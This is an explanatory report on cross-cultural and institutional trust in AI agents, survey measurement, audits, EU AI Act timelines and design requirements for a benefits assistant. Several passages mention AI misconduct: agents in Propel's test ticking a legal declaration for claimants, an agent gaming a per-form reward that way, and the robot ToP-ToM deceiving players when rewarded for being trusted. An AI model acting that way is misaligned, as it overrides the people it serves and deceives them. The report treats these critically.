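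How people feel about AI is a poor measure of whether they trust it, since some people who felt positive about AI did not trust its results. Gallup's question on trust covered only whether AI gives accurate information. People who used AI daily tended to trust it more, but the survey could not show whether use leads to trust or trust leads to use. Worry about AI may also have little to do with AI itself. Diego-Rosell told Gault that people who already live with stress may react more negatively to a new technology. Stress, rather than culture, is a likely explanation for the worry in Palestine.

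Other surveys show equally wide gaps between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey by Ipsos and Google in which 52% of people worldwide were at least somewhat excited about using AI for companionship. More than 20% were "extremely excited" in Nigeria, India and the United Arab Emirates, while 36% of Americans were not excited at all. In an Ipsos survey from 2025, the share who trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly ranged from 81% in Singapore to 31% in the United States. Between 2024 and 2025, nervousness about AI rose by 14 percentage points in India. Values learned in childhood do not change that fast, so more recent influences must also affect the answers.

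A country can rank high on one question and low on another. Japan ranked second from bottom on trust in government regulation, at 32%, yet Bautista and colleagues found Japanese people more comfortable than most with driverless cars and robotic surgery. Japanese participants in the chatbot experiment disliked a humanlike design. A single "trust in AI" score for Japan would hide these differences. Americans worried more than average about jobs and driverless cars but were close to average on robotic surgery.

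### Comparing answers across languages

Some differences in measured trust between countries come from the wording of the questionnaire. Yamagishi, for example, distinguished trust (*shinrai* in Japanese) from assurance (*anshin*, a word close to "peace of mind"). If a translator used *anshin* in a question about trust, the question would measure assurance instead, and the answers would look like a cultural difference.

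People can understand the term "AI" differently. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) describes interviews that Gallup held with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK before its survey. People mostly took AI to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused them, so Gallup defined AI through common uses and named tools, with examples to suit each country. The examples make the question easier to understand, but people in two countries may have different tools in mind. Many also refused to choose between feeling "hopeful" and "worried" because they felt both, so Gallup replaced that question with a separate one about each feeling.

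People also differ in how they answer survey questions. Some tend to agree with any statement, some prefer the ends of a scale and some stay near the middle. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) found that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than students in the United States and Canada, and that the American students chose the extremes most.

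Suppose that people in two countries have the same average opinion of a chatbot, 3.6 on a five-point scale whose midpoint is 3. People in one country report their opinions accurately, while people in the other exaggerate every distance from the midpoint by half, so their average answer is 3 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 3.9. A researcher would find a gap of 0.3 even though the average opinions are the same. Such exaggeration could explain some of the difference between the two groups of countries in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first experiment.

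Differences in how people use rating scales distort experiments within one country less than comparisons between countries. If people in a country add half a point to every answer, the extra half point cancels out when researchers compare two versions of a chatbot there. But if people exaggerate their answers, a real improvement of 0.4 could appear as 0.6. Researchers can correct for this by dividing each effect by the spread of answers in the same country. Games played for real money avoid rating scales, but their results also depend on how much people need the money and how much they like to gamble.

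Researchers can also test whether a set of questions measures the same thing everywhere. Amat-Lefort and colleagues found that each question was about as closely related to the underlying attitude in all three regions, which allowed them to compare weights. To compare average levels, researchers also need evidence that people with the same attitude in different countries give the same answers. A scale would pass the first test but fail the second if people in one country added half a point to every answer.

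The agent's performance may also differ between countries. Alkhamees, Alfageeh and colleagues (2026), who surveyed computer science students in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan, cite a study in which people who prompted AI in Arabic got working code only 27% of the time, the lowest rate of the three languages tested. Someone who trusts an AI less in Arabic than an American does in English may therefore be judging it accurately. A survey would record this as a cultural difference in trust, although the remedy is to improve the Arabic system rather than change people's attitudes.

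### Adapting to a place or guessing about a person

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that designers and regulators should take account of local culture instead of applying one rule everywhere. Much of this is uncontroversial. For example, a benefits agent should use the claimant's language and the right forms, and follow local law, and designers should test it in each language before release. These requirements depend on the place and hold for everyone who applies there.

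Country accounts for about 6% of the differences in trust, so guesses about a person's character based on their nationality will often be wrong. Generalizing about a region is no more reliable. Alkhamees and colleagues found that female students trusted AI less than male students in Saudi Arabia but saw no noticeable difference in Kuwait or Jordan, so adjusting an agent for "Middle Eastern women" would have been wrong for two of the three countries. In earlier American research, women had tended to trust AI more than men did.

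A wrong guess can also lower trust in the agent instead of raising it. In the emotional-support survey, perceived bias was the factor that lowered trust in Italy and Spain, and the measure of bias covered chatbots that make prejudiced assumptions about a user's cultural or religious background. It would be safer for an agent to start with a plain manner and let people choose a warmer or more formal one. It could also learn from their choices, if they can see and change what it has inferred.

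Adapting to a culture may be a bad idea even when the guess about it is correct. If a more human manner does increase trust in Brazil, a company could use it to make people there trust a chatbot more without making it more accurate, which would bring them closer to overtrust. In the most unequal countries, a carmaker that copied local preferences from the Moral Machine would build cars that favoured the rich. Local expectations are a good guide on matters people are entitled to decide for themselves, such as whether an agent may discuss a claim with a relative, and in that case the agent can ask the claimant.

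## Trust in the companies and governments behind an agent

Countries differ in their laws, governments and companies as well as their cultures, and all of these differences can affect how much people trust an agent. Institutional trust is trust in the companies, governments, laws and experts behind an agent. A claimant who has never used a form-filling agent may already have an opinion of the county office that offers it, the company that made it and the courts that would hear her complaint.

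### How trust passes from an institution to an agent

An institution can vouch for an agent, and the claimant can treat its recommendation as a second-hand report. She can use the rule from subjective logic to decide how much weight to give it. Suppose the office has tested the agent and holds an opinion of 0.9 belief and 0.1 uncertainty. If the claimant's belief in the office is 0.8, her own opinion of the agent becomes 0.72 belief and 0.28 uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.5, her projected probability that the agent will do well is 0.86. If her belief in the office is only 0.2, that probability is 0.59, not much above the 0.50 she would assume with no evidence.

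An office that has never tested an agent has no opinion of it to pass on, so even complete trust in the office should leave a user's trust in the agent at 0.50. People are unlikely to reason this carefully, because an office's logo looks the same on an untested chatbot as on a tested one.

Institutions can also reduce what people stand to lose when they rely on an agent. If the law requires the office to correct an agent's errors and repay any lost benefits, the claimant may use the agent without finding it more trustworthy. In Mayer and colleagues' model, the legal protection lowers the risk she perceives but does not change her trust in the agent.

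Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, found some evidence that trust passes from institutions to AI. Their online survey, a project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Each person answered questions about one kind of AI, chosen at random. Of those asked about healthcare AI, 52% were willing to trust it, compared with 42% to 45% for AI in recruitment, generative AI and AI in general. Because the assignment was random, differences between the people in each group can be ruled out as the main cause of this gap. Gillespie and colleagues attribute it to trust in doctors and to the direct benefit of a more accurate diagnosis, but the survey cannot separate the two.

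### Four routes to trust

The same survey tested a model with four routes to trust in AI: understanding it, expecting to benefit from it, worrying little about its risks, and having confidence in the institutions around it. In the model, trust in turn makes people more accepting of AI's use in society. The table gives the model's coefficients. The last column adds each route's direct link with acceptance to its indirect link through trust, using the model's coefficient of 0.43 between trust and acceptance.

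| Route | What people rated | Link with trust | Direct link with acceptance | Total link with acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Their understanding, skill and training | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Expected benefit | The benefits they expect from AI | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Reduced uncertainty | Their concern about risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Institutions | Laws and safeguards, and the organisations that develop and use AI | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

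A coefficient of 0.62 means that if two people match on the other routes but one has institutional confidence one standard deviation higher, the model predicts that person's trust will be 0.62 standard deviations higher. The institutional route to trust is by far the strongest. Expected benefit has the largest direct link with acceptance, which suggests that some people accept AI because it is useful, without particularly trusting it.

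Gillespie and colleagues call these factors "drivers" of trust but warn against inferring causes from the data. Respondents answered all the questions at one time, and someone who already trusts AI may assume that the laws are adequate. This is a serious possibility because 83% of people did not know of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, yet 43% thought the safeguards were sufficient. People in countries under the EU's AI Act, whose first obligations took effect just after the survey, rated safeguards no higher than people in other advanced economies did.

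The questions also overlap. The model's measure of trust includes whether AI applications are "safe and secure to use", and its measure of institutions includes whether the law helps make AI safe. A person who thinks AI is safe is likely to agree with both. The model accounts for 79% of the differences in trust, which is very high for a survey of attitudes. Some of that probably comes from asking similar things twice.

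### Emerging economies and the fall since 2022

In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Institutional confidence differed by a similar amount. In emerging economies, 55% thought the safeguards were adequate and 84% had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, compared with 37% and 64% in advanced economies. People in emerging economies also expected more benefits and had more training, but both groups were almost equally concerned about risks. These results fit the four-route model well, but they do not test it independently because the model is based on the same answers.

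Online panels in emerging economies overrepresent young, urban, affluent and university-educated people. The gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies remained when Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education, but they do not report adjusting for income, and high earners were about twice as likely as low earners to trust AI. The gap also does not show that people in advanced economies trust AI too little. Gillespie and colleagues describe their lower trust as reasonable caution, given the state of regulation and how little most people know about AI.

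Seventeen of the countries had also taken part in a survey in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Between the two surveys, the share of people who considered AI trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, and the share willing to rely on it fell from 52% to 43%. The share who were worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. Different people answered each time, and the comparison leaves out generative AI, which the first survey did not cover.

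Trust in institutions does not explain this fall well. The average rating of laws and safeguards stayed at 4.0 out of 7. In South Korea the rating rose from 3.4 to 4.0, but people became no more willing to rely on AI. In Japan it rose slightly, while the share willing to rely on AI fell from 43% to 21%. Confidence in companies and governments may have fallen, but the published comparison does not cover it.

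A more likely explanation, which Gillespie and colleagues favour, is that people had used AI more and run into its limitations. The share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71% over the same period. This explanation fits Guo and Yang's Beta model, in which early expectations count for less as experience grows. Institutional trust may therefore matter most for people who have little experience of an agent or never see its work.

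### Denmark and Romania

If trust in government generally carried over to AI, people in countries with trusted governments should trust AI more. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) checked this for Denmark and Romania, using a European Union survey from spring 2026 for trust in public institutions and the Melbourne survey for attitudes to AI.

| Share of people who | Denmark | Romania |
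|---|---|---|
| Tend to trust the national government | 59% | 31% |
| Tend to trust parliament | 67% | 25% |
| Tend to trust the legal system | 90% | 45% |
| Have confidence in the government's use of AI | About 71% | About 43% |
| Think AI laws and safeguards are adequate | 36% | 47% |
| Are willing to trust AI | 41% | 45% |

Danes trust their institutions far more than Romanians do, but they do not trust AI more. Romania's panel showed slightly more trust in AI, perhaps only because it had more graduates (56% against Denmark's 45%). Lucau and colleagues treat trust in AI as similar in the two countries.

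The comparison also reveals a problem with the four-route model, whose institutional route combines ratings of safeguards with confidence in organisations, including the government. Romanians rate the safeguards higher, but Danes have more confidence in their government's use of AI. In this case, trust in AI is higher where the safeguards are rated higher, but the route's single coefficient of 0.62 cannot show which part matters. Danes may rate the safeguards low because people who trust their parliament expect more of it, though nobody has tested this.

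Two countries are too few to settle the matter, and Danes who trust their parliament could still trust AI more than other Danes do. A survey by the consultancy PwC, which Lucau and colleagues cite, gives a more direct example of trust in an institution that does not extend to AI. About 40% of Danes were comfortable with AI recommendations in job applications and customer service, but only 15% were comfortable with them in law and the handling of public cases. People may trust a court because a judge listens to them, and an AI system that took over the judge's work would remove that reason for trust.

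### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

Institutional trust might matter more when people can choose between an agent from their own country and a foreign one. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Participants rated the Chinese model DeepSeek and the American ChatGPT from 1 to 5 for cognitive trust (competence and reliability) and affective trust (emotional support and willingness to confide). The table compares people whose institutional trust was one standard deviation below average with those one standard deviation above.

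| Kind of trust | Institutional trust | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive | High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Affective | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Affective | High | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

DeepSeek's lead over ChatGPT nearly disappears among people with low institutional trust. Each person rated both models, so a general habit of giving high ratings cannot easily explain why the lead varies with institutional trust. Such a habit, or a general readiness to trust, may explain why people with high institutional trust also rated ChatGPT higher. Chinese institutions do not vouch for ChatGPT, so only the change in DeepSeek's lead between people with low and high institutional trust (0.21 points for cognitive trust and 0.34 for affective trust) is good evidence that trust in the institutions carried over to the agent.

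This is compatible with the result from Denmark and Romania, because Huang and colleagues asked mainly about the government's handling of AI, such as whether it genuinely carries out its AI policies, rather than trust in the government as a whole. In both studies, people's views of how institutions govern AI seem more informative than their general trust in the state.

The Chinese survey also has limits. Many participants were students, whose average age was 19, and people in China usually have to get around official restrictions to use ChatGPT. Familiarity and convenience could therefore explain some of DeepSeek's lead. The survey also took place in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek suddenly became famous, and it measured everything at once, so it cannot establish cause and effect.

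The survey also does not show that the extra trust was deserved. Huang and colleagues suggest that people who trust the government see a Chinese model's content restrictions as protection rather than a fault, but the survey did not ask about this. If they are right, these users could trust an answer that leaves out something important, like the woman who was not told about the cheaper nasal spray.

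### Trust in businesses

Companies make most of the agents people use, and Americans do not have much confidence in how businesses handle AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 and 2024. Trust fell more sharply among people aged 18 to 29, from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all in this group rose from 29% to 41%. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes similar distrust of technology executives on both sides of the Atlantic.

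In the Melbourne survey, by contrast, younger people trusted AI more than older people. The surveys covered different countries and years, so attitudes may simply have changed, but they also asked about different things. A young person may trust a chatbot to summarise a lecture and distrust an employer that uses AI to reject job applicants, which would count against the view that trust in a machine is really trust in its makers. A designer who wants to know why people refuse an agent should therefore ask about the agent and the business separately, since making the agent more accurate will not reassure someone who objects to the business.

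### Do audits give people evidence?

A company can use an outside audit to earn trust without asking people to take its word. In the Melbourne survey, 74% of people agreed they would be more willing to trust an AI system if an independent third party had checked it. That was the lowest figure among the eight safeguards in the question. The highest, 86%, was for a right to keep one's data out of the system.

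These answers are weak evidence that audits increase trust, because participants did not see an audit and had little reason to object to one. The report nevertheless recommends that organisations invest in assurance, including third-party checks. KPMG, which helped to fund the research, sells auditing and services related to this kind of assurance, so it stands to gain from the recommendation. Gillespie and colleagues state that the university team worked independently, and KPMG would probably not have wanted third-party checks to rank low. Its commercial interest is still a good reason to seek evidence from other sources before accepting the recommendation.

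How much evidence an audit gives people depends on how often unsafe agents pass. Suppose 50 of every 100 agents are safe. A strict auditor passes 45 of the safe ones and 10 of the unsafe ones, so an agent with its certificate is safe 82% of the time. A lenient auditor passes 49 of the safe ones and 45 of the unsafe ones, so its certificate raises the chance that an agent is safe only from 50% to 52%. If both certificates raise a claimant's trust by the same amount, her trust would fail Jacovi and colleagues' test, because it would not respond to a change in the agent's quality.

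A current agreement in the United States will test this. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that officials met the companies on 3 December to discuss the next steps. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the accord carries no penalty for missing that date.

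A company's promise to hire an auditor does not yet provide evidence about any agent. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that the six companies that met with a White House working group have still not fully defined the "key areas" that their new controls must monitor. They also promised that by the end of January 2027 they would set up independent committees to review their compliance and write control standards. None of these deadlines requires them to publish the auditors' findings. The companies will also hire their own auditors, who have a reason to be lenient if they want to keep a client.

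The scope of the audits matters as much as their strictness. OpenAI and Anthropic make the two agents that ticked a legal declaration in Propel's test. An auditor could correctly find that their models are well protected against hackers without checking whether they sign forms for people. A claimant who heard only that the company had passed a safety audit might then trust its agent with the declaration. In that case, the audit would have made her trust less well calibrated.

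Audits can still do a lot of good even if the public never reads them. An auditor with access to a company's internal tests may find faults that the company then fixes, which also protects people who cannot refuse to deal with the agent. A county that buys an agent can employ someone to study the full audit and explain to claimants what it covers. But each step adds some uncertainty. If the auditor's belief in the agent is 0.9, the county's belief in the auditor is 0.9 and the claimant's belief in the county is 0.8, the claimant's resulting belief in the agent is only 0.65.

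Researchers could test whether people can tell a good audit from a poor one by showing some people a strict audit, others a lenient one and the rest none, then measuring how much each group relies on the agent. If the two audits had the same effect, companies that wanted only to gain trust would have good reason to choose the lenient auditor.

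## Turning ethical principles into design requirements

An auditor can check an agent only against written requirements. "Be honest" is too vague to be one, because two auditors could disagree about whether an agent that ticks a legal declaration for a claimant is dishonest or merely faulty. To turn it into one, somebody has to decide what to measure, what result is good enough and who must act when the agent falls short.

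### Why ethics supports trust

Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, argues that a society's ethics teaches people how to be trustworthy and how to recognise others who are. Kuipers uses "trust" to mean a willingness to be vulnerable, much as Mayer and colleagues do. Drivers can plan a journey because nearly everyone keeps to the correct side of the road and stops at red lights. Without these norms, they would have to prepare for anything other drivers might do. Shared norms make strangers predictable, so people can risk cooperating with them, and cooperation produces the resources a society needs to survive a crisis.

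Kuipers does not claim that this is the only purpose of ethics. Norms can also do harm. Customs of dress and speech show who belongs to a group, and people who assume that insiders are more trustworthy may discriminate against outsiders. An agent that learned its norms from one community could also learn that assumption.

An agent that maximises a narrow measure of success can destroy trust. *Trust and Cooperation* illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two partners in crime separately and offer both the same deal. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other gets four years. If both stay silent, they get one year each, and if both testify, they get three each. The table gives one player's results, and its last column adds a point for staying silent and subtracts one for testifying.

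| You | Your partner | Score counting only years in prison | Score including trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Stays silent | −1 | 0 |
| Testify | Stays silent | 0 | −1 |
| Stay silent | Testifies | −4 | −3 |
| Testify | Testifies | −3 | −4 |

If the score counts only years in prison, testifying is one point better than staying silent, whatever the partner does, so both players testify and serve three years each. If the score also counts trustworthiness, staying silent is one point better whatever the partner does, so both stay silent and serve only one year each.

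If the adjustment adds t points for silence and subtracts t for testifying, the comparison shifts by 2t, so t must be more than 0.5 to outweigh the year that testifying saves. If testifying saved five years, t would have to be more than 2.5. Kuipers accepts that the new scores no longer describe the prisoner's dilemma. A score probably omits something if maximising it leads to a plainly worse result than the alternatives.

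The new score also has a weakness, since it favours silence even when the partner is certain to testify. Other researchers explain cooperation by having the players meet repeatedly, so that betrayal leaves them worse off later. Kuipers considers these explanations fragile, partly because finite and infinite series of games give different results.

A form-filling agent that earns a point for every finished form has a similar problem, because it can finish fastest by ticking the legal declaration on the claimant's behalf. Claimants who found out might stop trusting more careful agents too. Rewarding the agent for being trusted would not solve this. When the card-playing robot ToP-ToM was given such a reward, it deceived players in ways they could not discover. Kuipers instead rewards the cooperative act itself.

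### Trustworthiness before trust

In a 2013 talk, the philosopher Onora O'Neill criticised the common aim of rebuilding trust. More trust is good only if it goes to people and organisations that deserve it. An organisation cannot control whether others trust it, but it can be competent, honest and reliable, and give people evidence they can use.

An organisation can also make itself vulnerable to the people its agent serves. O'Neill's example is a shop that lets unhappy customers return socks. A benefits office could similarly promise to repay any money a claimant loses through its agent's mistakes. The more mistakes the agent makes, the more this promise costs the office, so it gives claimants some evidence of the agent's quality.

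O'Neill's argument also affects what a requirement should measure. An office could meet a target such as "80% of claimants trust the assistant" by encouraging overtrust. It is better to set targets for what the agent does and use trust surveys to find people who have misunderstood it or been treated badly by it.

### From guidelines to law

The EU's expert group listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and in 2020 it turned them into a checklist that developers can use to assess themselves. *Recital 27*, in the preamble to the EU's 2024 AI Act, describes the seven principles as non-binding. The binding duties are in the Act's articles, and most of the demanding ones apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits. An assistant that only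 helps someone fill in a form may fall outside this category.

| Requirement in 2019 | Main counterpart in the Act | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Ban on harmful manipulation | Since February 2025 |
| | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems | From December 2027 |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems | From December 2027 |
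| Privacy and data governance | Quality of the data behind high-risk systems | From December 2027 |
| Transparency | Chatbots must make clear that they are AI | Since August 2026 |
| | Instructions for organisations that use high-risk systems | From December 2027 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data behind high-risk systems | From December 2027 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct | No deadline |
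| Accountability | Record-keeping and quality management for high-risk systems | From December 2027 |

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. A week before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities can have longer. A benefits office that starts using a high-risk system before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design has until 2 August 2030 to comply.

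The delay to the oversight duty is a particular loss because the duty deals directly with overtrust. Once it applies, developers will have to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an official bases an important decision about them on a high-risk system. The EU did not postpone this right, but it may have little effect before December 2027, when the rules that define "high-risk" start to apply.

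Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the law presumes a system complies if it follows an official European standard. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but no official standard yet defines that level.

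*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are largely cosmetic and have only bought the EU time. Claimants have the opposite complaint because they must wait longer for protection, though they can still use existing laws on data protection and discrimination.

Some duties do apply in December 2026. Clancy (2026) points out in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the delay did not affect the duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot. Organisations must also support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the amended wording they need not guarantee any particular level of it. A benefits office could probably comply by running a short course, even if its caseworkers kept approving forms without reading them.

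The 2026 changes also clarify who enforces the rules. If one company makes both an agent and the model behind it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for the agents in Propel's test, the Commission's AI Office supervises that company. The national authority normally still supervises a benefits office that uses the agent.

### The ban on manipulation

The European Commission's *AI Act* bans nine practices, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. These two bans cover all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The ban on manipulation covers techniques that people are unaware of and techniques that are deliberately manipulative or deceptive. But it applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

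The harm condition excludes much of the behaviour that makes an agent untrustworthy. A chatbot that builds up a user's trust before recommending a paid brand of nasal spray would probably not break the ban, because the user loses only the difference in price. An assistant that invented a risk of prosecution to stop eligible people from claiming food benefits would be much more likely to break it. It might also break the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, which covers people's social and economic situation as well as age and disability.

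The main American counterpart to the EU's requirements is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It lists similar qualities, such as safety, privacy, transparency and fairness, and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations decide how much risk to tolerate. The framework could help a benefits office find and track problems, but neither NIST nor the EU specifies an acceptable error rate.

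### Two objections to "trustworthy AI"

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's expert group, criticized the group's guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He called "trustworthy AI" a marketing story invented by industry and argued, as Ryan later did, that only people can be trustworthy. He also objected that the group had dropped its "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens.

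The AI Act partly addresses Metzinger's warning that ethics guidelines would take the place of law. It bans social scoring on penalty of fines, but it excludes military uses, including autonomous weapons. The phrase "trustworthy AI" is harmless if it means AI that people have good reason to rely on, made by companies that are accountable for its failures. Metzinger's warning still applies to a company that advertises its benefits software as trustworthy before the duties for high-risk systems take effect.

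In 2023, when the Act was still a draft, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford argued that the EU treats AI as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable and then expects citizens to trust it. The fraud check from the discussion of fairness illustrates the difference between acceptable risk and trust. It wrongly flags 50 of the 1,750 honest claimants, or 2.9%, so an assessor who accepts any rate below 3% would approve it. But an honest claimant in group A has a 5% risk of being wrongly flagged and had no say in that limit. She may also care about things that are hard to express as a risk, such as whether anyone will listen to her.

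The EU's choice to regulate acceptable risk is sensible, because a regulator can check risk but cannot make people trust a machine. This reasoning supports the duties the law imposes, but not the expectation that trust will follow. It also doesn't settle who should decide which risks are acceptable, and the people who bear those risks have a strong claim to take part in the decision.

### Involving the people affected

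Value-sensitive design is a method for involving the people a system affects in its design. Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing it in the 1990s, and Kuipers describes it as a general way of making information systems compatible with human values. Designers work out who these people are and which values are at stake, study the people through interviews and trials, and examine how particular features support or undermine the values. They go back and forth between these tasks as they learn more.

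Suppose a benefits office in an EU country wants an assistant that explains benefits and fills in claim forms with people. Claimants and caseworkers would use it, but the method also covers people who never would, such as a claimant's children, or a brother whose income the claimant has to declare. The office should seek out people who started a claim and gave up, because a panel of successful claimants could miss the worst problems. In interviews, the designers might learn that some women share a phone with their husband and do not want him to read their answers.

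The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that value-sensitive design does not explain how to distinguish a moral value from a preference. Consultation can also change nothing if the office has already bought the assistant. The panel would be harder to ignore if it could delay the launch.

### Four requirements for a benefits assistant

The table turns four principles into requirements for this assistant. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real office would have to justify its own.

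| Principle | Measure | Threshold | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Test claims with a statement that has no basis in the claimant's answers | At most 1 in 100 | Developer |
| | Legal declarations the assistant makes for the claimant | None | Developer |
| Non-discrimination | Share of eligible people in each group who finish a correct claim | At least 85% in every group, with gaps of no more than 5 points | Developer before launch, office afterwards |
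| Contestability | Time until a person with power to change the result answers a challenge | 10 working days in 95% of cases | Office |
| | Share of planted errors that this person corrects | At least 95% | Office |
| Respect for local norms | Details the assistant shares with relatives without the claimant's permission | None | Developer |
| | Objections from a panel of claimants in each language | A written answer to each before launch | Office |

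Testing alone is a weak safeguard for the legal declaration. An assistant that wrongly made the declaration in 1% of claims would have a 5% chance of passing 300 test claims without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 50,000 claims a year, it would make about 500 wrongful declarations. It is safer to build the form so that only the claimant can tick the declaration box, after she has seen the full text.

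The developer cannot block unsupported statements in the same way, because the assistant has to write something in the other fields. Tests of honesty should also check for omissions. For instance, testers could invent a claimant who also qualifies for help with rent and check whether the assistant mentions that help.

The minimum of 85% in every group prevents the office from closing a gap by making the assistant worse for the better-served group. To measure completion, the office would have to contact a random sample of people who gave up and find out whether they were eligible. It would also need to know each person's group, and many will be reluctant to give their ethnicity to an agency that can stop their benefits.

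The European Union now allows developers and users of AI to process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also protect the data, share it with nobody and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A trial with paid volunteers, separate from real claims, would address much of the reluctance.

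The planted errors are needed because an appeals process can be fast and still reject everybody. The office should also count how many people with a wrong result appeal, since the deadline is easy to meet if nobody does.

Respect for local norms is the hardest of the four to measure. The assistant can ask each claimant in private whether it may discuss her claim with relatives. The panel's objections can reveal other problems, such as a form of address that older people find rude, but having few objections does not prove that the assistant is respectful.

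### When honesty puts people off

Honesty and non-discrimination can conflict even if the assistant makes no mistakes. Suppose 1,000 eligible people in each of two groups start a claim. Before they sign, the assistant shows them the full declaration, which warns that a false statement can lead to prosecution. In group A, 880 people finish, but only 760 do in group B, where many people have relatives with insecure immigration status. The assistant is honest with everyone but fails both thresholds for non-discrimination. If it left out the warning, 900 people in each group would finish, but they would sign without knowing that they could be prosecuted for a false statement.

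Kuipers's criticism of the Moral Machine, the game about whom a self-driving car should kill, suggests looking for a solution earlier. A well-designed car would have slowed down where the road narrowed, before it faced such a choice. Similarly, the assistant could explain at the start that the office corrects honest mistakes and prosecutes only deliberate fraud, and offer an appointment with a caseworker. But this explanation has to be true. It would have misled parents dealing with the Dutch tax office, which demanded full repayment for very small mistakes.

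Suppose the explanation raises completion to 89% in group A and 82% in group B, so the assistant still fails both thresholds. Legislators decide what the declaration must contain. Within those limits, the head of the benefits office should decide what to do next after hearing from people in group B, publish the reasons, and answer for the decision to elected politicians and the courts. The developer should not decide because it has an interest in launching the product, and neither should the assistant, because it could only apply weights that somebody else had chosen. The body that enforces equality law can also check the decision, and under the 2026 changes it can obtain documents about the assistant through the market regulator.

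There is a good case for keeping the warning and paying for more caseworkers to help group B. A caseworker can call someone who gave up and help her finish, but someone who never saw the warning may learn of the danger only when she is accused of fraud. If the office cannot afford the extra caseworkers, it should delay the launch.

### What a test can miss

*Trust and Cooperation* warns that a model can fail because of something its makers never thought to include. One health insurer's model used treatment costs to estimate how ill patients were. Minority patients had received less treatment for the same illness, so the model rated them as less ill than they were. A test that checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions could have missed the problem.

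The benefits assistant's requirements could fail in a similar way. The office might count every correct claim as a success even if families waited months for the money. The assistant could also meet every threshold while applying an unjust benefit rule, a problem that has to be resolved through politics rather than software testing.

Some claimants will also have circumstances that nobody foresaw. A woman who has just left a violent husband may be unable to get his payslips, although the form requires them. The assistant can truthfully tell her that her claim is incomplete and direct her to an appeal, but she will still have no money for food. The office therefore needs a caseworker who can make exceptions, and a named manager who can switch the assistant off even when it is meeting all its targets.
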